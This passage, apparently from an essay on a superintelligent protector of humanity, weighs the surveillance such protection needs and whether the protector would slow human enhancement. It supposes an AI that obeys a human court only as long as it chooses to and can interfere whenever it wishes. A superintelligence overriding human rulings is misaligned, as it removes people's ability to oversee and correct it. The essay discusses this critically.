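Even narrow protection might require a lot of surveillance, because a virus can be made in a small room. A human court could decide when the superintelligence may search a house, but only as long as the superintelligence accepted its rulings. Sparrow's complaint about kind masters would still apply, since the protector could interfere whenever it chose. But unlike wards, the townspeople would be running their hospital, their schools and their own lives.

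Protection could also limit enhancement. Someone whose ability had reached 1,000 could probably design a plague that nobody at 70 could imagine, so the protector would have a reason to slow people's development for the safety of others rather than for their own good. It might license the most powerful enhancements, as governments license explosives, and monitor their users more closely. People could then run their own affairs as adults and still always need a protector, much as most adults today rely on the police.
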